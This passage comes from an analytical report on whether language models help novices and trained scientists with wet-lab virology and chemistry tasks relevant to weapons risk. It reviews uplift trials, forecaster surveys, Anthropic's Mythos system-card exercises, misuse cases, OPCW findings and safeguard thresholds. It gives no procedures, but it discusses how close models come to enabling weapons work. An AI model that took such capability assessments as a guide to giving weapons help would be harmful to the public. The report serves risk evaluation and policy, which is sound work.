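Active Site attributes the noisy main result to the chance of completing the sequence being the product of the chances for each task. Multiplying the success rates in the table gives about 2% with models and 1% without, well below the observed rates, because the tasks were not independent. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task, and someone capable or persistent enough to complete one task was probably more likely to complete the others. The main result therefore depends on nine unusually successful people. If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

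Partial progress is a more sensitive measure because it includes the people who never finished. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

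Models therefore probably helped people to start and to get further. This matters for risk only if the people who got further would have finished with more time, and an eight-week trial can't show whether they would.

### The pooled estimate and the trial's low power

Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. It produces a separate estimate for each task, adjusted towards the others, and accounts for differences in ability between participants. For the core sequence, it estimates that access to language models multiplied the success rate by 1.32. The 95% credible interval is 0.69 to 2.35, meaning that there is a 95% chance the true value lies in that range if the statistical model is right. The raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because it also draws on results from the tasks where the group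 with language models did better.

For a new "typical" task of the same kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that models help on such a task is 85.5%. The 1.42 estimate is probably the most useful single number from the trial, but it describes one task and doesn't measure the uplift for a whole project. The researchers planned this analysis after the trial, and it relies on the tasks being similar enough that results on one help estimate the effect on another. Other versions of the analysis gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

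If the true baseline for the core sequence is 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 would raise it to about 9%, and the upper limit of 2.35 would raise it to only about 16%.

The main comparison had low statistical power, which is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and needed about 150 people for 90% power. At the much lower success rate they observed, the power was only about 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds (from a baseline success rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% for detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The trial would probably have missed the effect of a model that nearly doubled the number of people who finished. It is fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

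### What forecasters expected

Many people had expected a very large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Model and internet | Ratio | Difference in points |
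|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but the ratio between their two medians is almost the same as the pooled estimate for the core sequence. Their main mistake was expecting the work to be much easier for beginners than it was. Jia and colleagues, who argue that lab inexperience is a weak barrier, also rely on experienced scientists' estimates of how quickly people learn basic skills. The virologists' forecasts are a reason for caution about such estimates, although 17 people is a small sample.

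The survey also asked about the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change seems reasonable because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

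Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought novices' laboratory skill affected the risk, but they expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to produce a much smaller increase in outbreaks.

### Video, and a task that was easier than expected

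Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, even though members of the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some practical skills better than text does. This fits the idea of somatic tacit knowledge, because viewers can copy a movement that nobody has managed to describe.

Both groups had YouTube, so whatever it taught them is part of the baseline. If videos already teach some of the physical skills that sceptics think beginners lack, the barrier is lower than the sceptics believe, but language models did not lower it. The ratings are also a rough measure of usefulness, because participants compared YouTube with each model separately. YouTube could have come first even if the models together were more helpful.

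Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the work seems to have been about equally hard for both.

Growing cells was much easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, and 55% of the internet group managed it without a mentor. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because it depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The result supports the claim by Jia and colleagues that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, at least in a well-equipped laboratory with unlimited attempts.

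Growing cells was also the task with the largest gain from models in percentage points. The model group did worse only at assembling DNA, which begins with work that people do entirely at a computer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models could help with written knowledge but not with practical skill.

### Recounting the failures on one task

Before starting lab work, participants in the DNA task had to choose the right components from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. Of the 77 people with language models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, about four in five people who chose correctly then failed in the lab, which looks like strong evidence that a lack of practical skill held them back.

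In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a different count in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They explain that many participants had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right combination with the wrong method. Only 29 had made a choice that could have worked.

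| Outcome in the model group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Made a choice that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The recount reclassifies 27 failures as the result of a choice made before the bench work, and the number of successes stays the same. Those 27 people could not have succeeded whatever their manual skill, so their failures are not evidence that practical skill was the obstacle.

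Wrong advice from the models probably explains many of the participants' bad choices. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and performed badly when prompts were poorly written. AISI had reported in 2025 that models working alone had difficulty completing a related design task from start to finish. A better model could have corrected the participants' bad choices without teaching anyone a physical skill.

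The 41% is best read as a high estimate of bench success, because the 31 people who made unworkable choices might also have been worse at the bench. If all 31 would have failed even with correct choices, the total would have stayed at 12 successes out of 60, or 20%. If, with correct choices, they would have done as well as the other 29, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. The notebooks can't show where the true figure lies between these two.

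Using each person's last attempt could also have put some failures in the wrong row. Someone might have made a workable choice, carried out the experiment badly, wrongly blamed the choice and switched to a worse one. The recount would class this as a failure of choice, even though the first mistake was in the lab work. A wrong choice also doesn't always mean that a model gave wrong advice, since the participant might have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed.

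These counts cover only the model group. They help explain why its members failed, but not why they did no better than the internet group, whose members had to make the same choice. Explaining that would require the same recount for both groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts better. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. More uplift seems likely in choosing components, but better choices would help only people who could then do the bench work. Even on the recount, 17 of the 29 people who had made a workable choice did not succeed.

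### Los Alamos and the UK institute

A trial could measure bench skill more directly by giving everyone the right components before the practical part. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended this kind of design after their pilot at Los Alamos, in which ten employees attempted a three-day task. They would divide a procedure into segments and let people attempt each one even if they had failed the previous one.

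On the pilot's first attempt, nearly all of the difference between the groups arose on the second day. All five people with OpenAI's o1 and four of the five with only the internet completed the first day's work. Three of the five with o1 then completed the second day, compared with one of the remaining four without it. Everyone who reached the third day finished, for a total of three people with o1 and one without. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would still have a lead at least this large by chance about 26% of the time.

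The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio, but people found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. With o1 that problem seemed to disappear, but some answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A beginner can easily see that a button is missing, but one in the Active Site trial who got the wrong advice about components might not have found out until the experiment failed.

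Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed descriptions of where people succeed and fail, rather than statistical power, because people and conditions vary too much. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since its main comparison was inconclusive even with 153 people, and the notebooks and conversations explained much that the success rates could not. But the argument goes too far, because when people vary a lot, a researcher needs a large randomised comparison to tell whether a model helped or the people who had it were more able.

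Pencharz and colleagues call human trials the "gold standard" for measuring a model's helpfulness and say that AISI has run several. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no numbers for these results and doesn't mention a comparison group, although AISI says it hopes to publish more.

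Novices who succeed with a model might have succeeded without it. Five people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence with only the internet. The link between heavier model use and success is also hard to interpret, because motivated people may ask more questions and work harder, and people who get further into an experiment have more to ask about.

Active Site found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use might have helped considerably or not at all. This doesn't contradict AISI's observation, but it gives little support to the idea that using a model more improves results. How people used the models may have mattered more. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can be the easiest way for a beginner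 to show what has gone wrong.

### The case for repeating the trial

The Active Site trial could have underestimated or overestimated what a novice could do elsewhere. The researchers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking participants to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. Righetti argues in the METR post that such a trial measures both a model's ability and people's ability to use it, so its results may go out of date as people get more practice, even if the models stay the same.

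Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and all the models it tested are now more than a year old. Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for the LAB-Bench question set. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, since the first took four people more than a year.

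Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues made a median prediction that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those predictions before the SecureBio and RAND recount, which suggests that more of the failures came from mistakes newer models can avoid.

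## How the user's own training changes which knowledge matters

The laboratory trials at Active Site and Los Alamos tested people with little or no laboratory training. A trained scientist asking the same model the same questions could gain a very different amount. Suppose a violin buzzes on one note, and a model correctly suggests that a seam has come open. A beginner may not know what a seam is or how to check it. An amateur repairer can tap along the edge, find the gap and glue it. A professional would have checked the seams without asking. All three get the same knowledge from workshop experience, but only the amateur gains much from it.

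Grading answers by the source of their knowledge doesn't account for what the user already knows, so it makes most sense if the imagined user is a novice. For a specialist, the order of the levels might even reverse. A virologist already has much of the laboratory experience in their own field, so a textbook answer about a subject they never studied, such as statistics, could help them more than expert advice on virology.

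### Who gains most

One view is that novices gain the most uplift because they start with the least knowledge. The opposing view is that trained people gain the most because they can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones. Chan and colleagues suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices for this reason. They also suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists may mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

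A simple model shows how both views could be right. Let k be the chance that someone would get a problem right unaided, q the chance that the model's answer is right, and u the chance that the person asks clearly, believes the right answer and can apply it. Ignoring cases where the model talks someone out of a correct answer:

gain = (1 − k) × q × u

The numbers below are invented, with q set at 80%.

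| Person | Unaided (k) | Can use the answer (u) | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 20% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 points |
| Trained generalist | 30% | 70% | 69% | 2.3 | 39 points |
| Specialist | 90% | 95% | 98% | 1.1 | 8 points |

The novice has the largest ratio, but the generalist has the largest difference. The ranking also depends on the model. If a better model asked the novice clarifying questions and corrected their misunderstandings, u might rise from 20% to 60%. The novice's gain would then be about 46 points, more than the generalist's. So the dispute is partly about how much skill a user needs to get good help from a model, which may vary by model.

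The obvious way to test the effect of training is to give people at each level the same task, with and without the same model. OpenAI's 2024 trial nearly did this. Its experts gained more than its students, but the experts also had a less restricted version of the model.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Claude 4 models wrote better plans than people with only the internet. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 participants, hired through two outside companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The company takes the result as a sign that models could help "a non-expert malicious actor". But Anthropic's post doesn't say how much biology the participants knew, so the trial is doubtful evidence about novices.

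Anthropic was clearer about participants' training in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks.) Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but without weapons or defence expertise, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that has a published method. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, and a mistake on any of these would make the whole procedure fail.

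| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable.

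If the 18 points were equally difficult and independent, which they surely aren't, an average of 6.6 failures would mean that about one protocol in 3,700 had none. At 4.3 failures it would be about one in 140, and at 1.8 about one in seven. A large relative improvement can therefore leave almost every protocol unworkable, while a further improvement of similar size could make success fairly common. Anthropic says that even a protocol with a perfect score would be hard to carry out.

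The groups were too small for fine comparisons between models. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes on average than people with the older Opus 4.5. This might be chance, or it might be because the earlier Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Training may help people mainly by letting them use a model's full ability, rather than by helping them check what it tells them. In the last row of the table, the biologists did about as well as the model alone, whereas the novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based study often scored well below the models they were using. If the biologists had been catching many of the model's mistakes, they should have done better than it did alone. The comparison between the biologists and the model isn't quite fair, since the model had extra tools when it worked alone and there were only five runs.

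### What experts add

Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Expert graders judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed participants' unworkable ideas in detail without correcting them. But experts in virology or weapons defence who worked with the model consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities its users already have.

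The experts' better plans are weak evidence of larger uplift, because experts could have written good plans without the model. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on a separate rating of how much the model helped. The scale runs from 0, for information no better than textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. This scale also grades answers by source, but most of its grades refer to the kind of person who could have given the answer. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody gave the model a 4.

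Several of these experts independently concluded that "the model helps most where the user knows least". One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. This warning deserves a lot of weight, because someone who can't tell that an answer is wrong will count it as help, and in the Scale AI study novices who said they were certain were right less than half the time. Ratings of helpfulness could therefore support the first view of uplift even if the second is true.

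Ratings also vary between people with similar training. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

### Specialists and generalists

A harmless exercise gives a better comparison, because independent graders judged the results. In June 2026 Anthropic asked six PhD-level biologists to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each worked with Claude Mythos 5 and a partner skilled in using language models. Three were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

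Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". That is plausible, but six teams are too few to establish it. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and now and then even if specialists kept a modest advantage, so the result fits either explanation. Because every team had the model, the exercise also doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

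A similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 had two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic attributes the specialists' remaining advantage to their ability to spot small technical problems and suggest alternatives. For instance, they noticed a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. In Anthropic's other tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

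Together, the two exercises are fair evidence that a model can bring a trained generalist close to a specialist on written tasks. They provide little evidence about novices, because every biologist had a PhD and the partners knew how to get the most from a model, which an ordinary beginner would not.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in Anthropic's November card for the next model. A team of subject experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 16 hours with it. For a specialist, the time saved may be most of the uplift, and a test that only counts correct answers would miss it. But the plans probably wouldn't work, so saving about 13 working days on them is worth much less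 than it seems.

According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's judgement that the model cannot replace the rarest experts depends mostly on the model's failures in exercises with expert and non-expert users. A more skilful group might have worked around the same failures, so the choice of users is important. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about the November model but doubts that this method would give warning before someone learned to overcome the model's weaknesses.

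### The missing laboratory trial

All these results with trained people come from written work. As of December 2026, no public wet-lab trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without a language model. Chan and colleagues mention successful gene-editing experiments by junior researchers who used the CRISPR-GPT system. These experiments show that trained people can use a model's help in a laboratory, but Chan and colleagues mention no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the system added.

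This gap matters because the main reason for doubting written results is that beginners can't carry out a good plan, which applies much less to people who already work in a laboratory. The novice trials can't show whether trained people would turn better plans into better experiments, or whether they would succeed just as often without the model and only finish sooner with it.

Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices. Suppose trained people succeeded at a task 60% of the time without a model and 75% of the time with one. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. That is roughly twice as many people in total as in the Active Site trial, and all of them would have to be working scientists. A cheaper design would have each person do several comparable tasks, some with a model and some without,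 and measure time and failed attempts as well as success. The tasks would also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well on its basic tasks, including the people with only the internet.

In its April card, Anthropic wrote that it was supporting longer studies of how laboratory skill and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

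### Five cases involving scientists

Some evidence about trained users now comes from real use of models rather than from trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons work. The users were working scientists who reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It banned the accounts and withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributes the decision to withhold names partly to uncertainty about the researchers' aims.

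Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that the cases cannot show what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions. Scientists might get round the regional restrictions to keep their work secret, or simply because they want the best available tools.

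The cases do show that trained scientists will go to some trouble to get a model's help, and they show what the scientists use it for. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study design, data analysis, the scientific literature and writing. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, partly because the researcher was using its weakest models. In another case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Neither kind of help fits easily on a scale from textbooks to laboratory experience, because a scientist may already know everything in a document and still want a model to write it.

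The cases cannot show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and could only choose from activity it had detected. A separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

They also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic's description of the help as clerical is an informed reading of the conversations, without a comparison group. Even the one-hour grant application is hard to interpret without knowing how long its author normally takes to write one, whether it was any good, and whether the time saved went into experiments.

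## Whether the argument carries over to chemistry

Nearly all the public trials of people using language models for scientific work are in biology. But developers and governments often treat chemical and biological misuse as one subject, "ChemBio", which makes it easy to assume that a finding in one science holds in the other.

The argument for grading questions by source has the same form in chemistry as in biology. Textbook facts are equally public in both subjects, and papers can be hard to find in either. But how strong the argument is depends on how much of a practised scientist's skill is written down, and on how much a model helps someone without that skill. Chemistry and biology could easily differ in both respects.

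### The public evidence

| Kind of evidence | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Private question sets with expert scores | AISI, more than 280 questions | AISI, more than 280 questions |
| Hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP | 1,273 | 408 |
| Written trials with an internet-only group | RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Scale AI and SecureBio, Gupta and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
| Laboratory trials with an internet-only group | Active Site, Los Alamos | None public, it seems, as of December 2026 |

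Chemistry has more question-based tests than other kinds of evidence. AISI has a private question set, and *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* describes a public benchmark of more than 2,700 general chemistry questions. On average, the best models outscored the best chemists in that study, but they struggled with some basic tasks and gave overconfident answers.

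The benchmark does not test for misuse, but its results weaken the case for using easy chemistry questions as a rule-out test. If models that beat professional chemists overall still fail some basic questions, a low score on those questions would not show that a model poses little risk. Newer models may now get these questions right, so an evaluator would first have to check which basic questions strong models answer reliably.

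Biology scores can't easily be converted into chemistry scores. AISI's chemistry experts scored higher than its biology experts on the general questions but lower on troubleshooting, so which subject looks harder depends on the test and on who took it. The statistical method that Ellison and colleagues used could put questions from both subjects on one difficulty scale, but they applied it only to biology benchmarks. In its simplest form, the method also assumes that a single ability underlies all the answers, which an evaluator can't take for granted when asking whether biology results carry over to chemistry.

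Developers' own reports don't fill the gap. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for how developers should describe such tests. These reports were among the most detailed available. According to Gupta and colleagues, work on STREAM found that no report met the standard.

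A combined label can also hide how little of the testing covers chemistry. Chemistry makes up 24% of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. If a new model's chemistry score rose by 20 points and its biology score stayed the same, the combined score would rise by only about five points.

OpenAI applies one "High" threshold to both biology and chemistry, but its TroubleshootingBench uses biologists' protocols, and ProtocolQA comes from a benchmark of biology tasks. The three chemistry experts who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed. Even if they had agreed, three ratings without a comparison group could not have shown how much the model adds.

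### A planning trial that included chemistry

The exception in the table is the trial by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights. It had 527 participants, 137 of them in chemistry. The chemistry participants had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in it. They wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

Forty-five participants planned with the model, 47 planned without it, and the other 45 planned without it and then used it to revise their plans on a second day. Each plan's scores came from four to six ratings by experts who did not know whether the writer had used the model.

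A gain counted as a material improvement only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, covered at least 10% of the measure's range, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. In chemistry, the trial found no technical improvement. The gain for revised plans came close to the threshold on the operational measures, which cover the non-scientific side of a plan.

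That gain is hard to attribute to the model because nobody revised a plan without it. A second day's work could have improved the plans on its own.

Requiring a gain in both comparisons is a sensible protection against this, but it makes the test strict. If the model's true effect on some measure were exactly at the 10% line, the measured gain would fall below it by chance about half the time in each comparison. If the comparisons were independent, the model would pass on that measure at most one time in four. The chemistry result is therefore better evidence against a large technical benefit from this model than against a modest one.

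The trial also suggests that expert approval of a model's instructions should not be treated as a sign of uplift. Experts rated the instructions as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of chemistry cases and 19% of biology cases, yet the trial did not confirm a material improvement in either subject. One possible explanation is that chemistry participants with only the internet also found good instructions. The two percentages do not show which subject is harder, because a separate panel of technical experts rated each subject and the panels may have applied different standards.

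Gupta and colleagues conclude that evaluators must test each area independently. Their results support this, since the only material improvement was in the radiological area, and a trial limited to biology would have missed it. By the same reasoning, a result in biology is weak evidence about chemistry, whether it is null or a large gain.

A more direct test would give beginners harmless laboratory tasks in both subjects, with and without a model, and compare how much the model improved their performance in each. This test would need many participants. If different people did the chemistry and the biology, detecting a difference between the two gains would take about four times as many participants as detecting a single gain of the same size. Active Site's study had 153 participants, which was already too few to detect a moderate effect in one subject.

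### The chemical weapons watchdog on tacit knowledge

Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, had a working group study AI for a year. The group's findings appear in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group thinks people could misuse AI tools to reduce the expertise and time harmful work requires. It also expects that combining AI with automated laboratories could make chemistry less dependent on "tacit human expertise".

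In an automated laboratory a machine does the work, so the person may need less know-how. Graded questions don't test for this, because they measure only whether a model can put know-how into words. AISI's 2024 questions had an area on automating biology but none on automating chemistry.

The OPCW group's conclusion is a judgement about where the technology is heading, not a measurement of how much less skill people need. The group notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings. In its report, the group uses "AI" to mean specialised chemistry software as well as language models, so its concern is not evidence that a chatbot has a chemist's experience.

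The group also warns about accidents, writing that misuse may come from "insufficient expertise, or over-reliance on automated outputs" as well as from bad intentions. Uplift trials mostly count successes, so they could miss a beginner who follows a confident wrong answer and gets hurt. The overconfident answers on the general chemistry benchmark make this a reasonable worry, although neither source counts such accidents.

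Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the group's 16 recommendations, which include continuously monitoring AI and automated laboratories. They describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, and leave political questions to the OPCW's director-general and member states. The European Union (2026) has welcomed the report.

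### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran both chemical and biological weapons programmes in the early 1990s, so its history allows a rare comparison of the two within one organisation. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders.

According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The biological programme appears to have harmed nobody. The cult's chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to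 Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

At the study's launch, according to Global Security Newswire, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Bleek similarly thinks the case highlights how important tacit knowledge is for working with living organisms, somewhat in contrast to the chemical work.

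Danzig's remark is about trained chemists, for whom written instructions may be enough because their training has already supplied what the instructions leave out. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe that says to fold in the flour because they have learned in a kitchen what folding means. The remark doesn't imply that chemistry has no tacit knowledge, and it includes no estimate of what an untrained person could do with the same text. But if the contrast between the two sciences is right, scores on written knowledge and on laboratory experience would differ in importance between biology and chemistry, and evaluators would need to check a scale from biology before using it for chemistry.

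The cult's history only weakly supports the contrast, because the two programmes could have ended differently for many reasons. Bleek thinks the cult's often bungling approach contributed as much to its biological failure as the inherent difficulty of the work. The head of the biological programme had trained in the wrong speciality, a staffing problem that doesn't show the knowledge couldn't have been written down. Global Security Newswire reports that leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, and that police activity caused the cult to shelve its programmes several times. Chance may also have played a part, since two independent projects that each have a 50% chance of success will end differently half the time.

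The evidence is also weaker for the biological programme than for the chemical one. Japanese investigators were more interested in the chemical programme because it had caused casualties. Nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team did, well over a decade after the events. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research and so is not a fully independent check on the study, warns that generalisations from such an idiosyncratic case need "a grain of salt".

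The case also cannot be used to measure uplift from language models. The cult's members worked with the books, papers and colleagues available to them in the early 1990s, so their record doesn't show what people can do with a model, or what they can do without one today. The cult's biological failure and its chemical attacks therefore do not show whether models add to the danger.

Brent and McKelvey argue from chemistry to biology when they cite Breivik's chemical work. That part of their argument requires the two sciences to be alike in how much someone can accomplish with written guidance, while Danzig's contrast requires them to differ. Anyone who relies on one of these cases therefore needs to explain why the other doesn't count against it.

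## How developers, evaluators and lawmakers use the distinction

Developers release new models every few months and have to choose safeguards each time, before researchers have settled how much models help beginners or whether results from biology hold in chemistry. Broadly, a developer applies stronger safeguards if a new model has crossed a capability threshold or might have. Most of the public decisions so far were made because a model might have crossed the threshold, without confirmation that it had.

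### Anthropic's decision in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic says it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific or technical training because the model had better test results. The safeguards included automatic filters that check users' messages and the model's replies to block a narrow class of harmful information.

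The evidence came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests laboratory-experience knowledge, and from Anthropic's planning trials, which tested whether people could turn information into a written plan. Within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them. Anthropic acknowledges that planning trials leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. Its only laboratory evidence was the eight-person pilot that had found no uplift.

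A developer can have good reason to act on evidence like this even if it thinks the model is probably safe. Let p be the chance that the model would give dangerous help, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate research they block. Safeguards are worth having if:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If H is 20 times C, the developer should act whenever p is above 5%. In the earlier hypothetical textbook test, the estimated chance of danger was about 1% after a failure and 11% after a pass. A developer with a 5% limit would apply safeguards only after a pass, although the pass was almost no evidence of danger. The weakness of this argument is that nobody has good estimates of H or C.

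### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

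In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Mythos 5.1 as passing because the model is generally more capable than earlier models it already treated as passing. The automated tests for CB-1 include the Virology Capabilities Test and long written design tasks, so the evidence comes from laboratory-experience questions and from planning. Higher scores on these tests would now change little, because the safeguards for this level are already in place.

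The scale from textbooks to laboratory experience does not reach the expertise that CB-2 describes. SecureBio's World Class Biology question set goes further, with 96 questions on advanced knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* cites SecureBio's statement that a score of 14% is above the average for biologists with PhDs.

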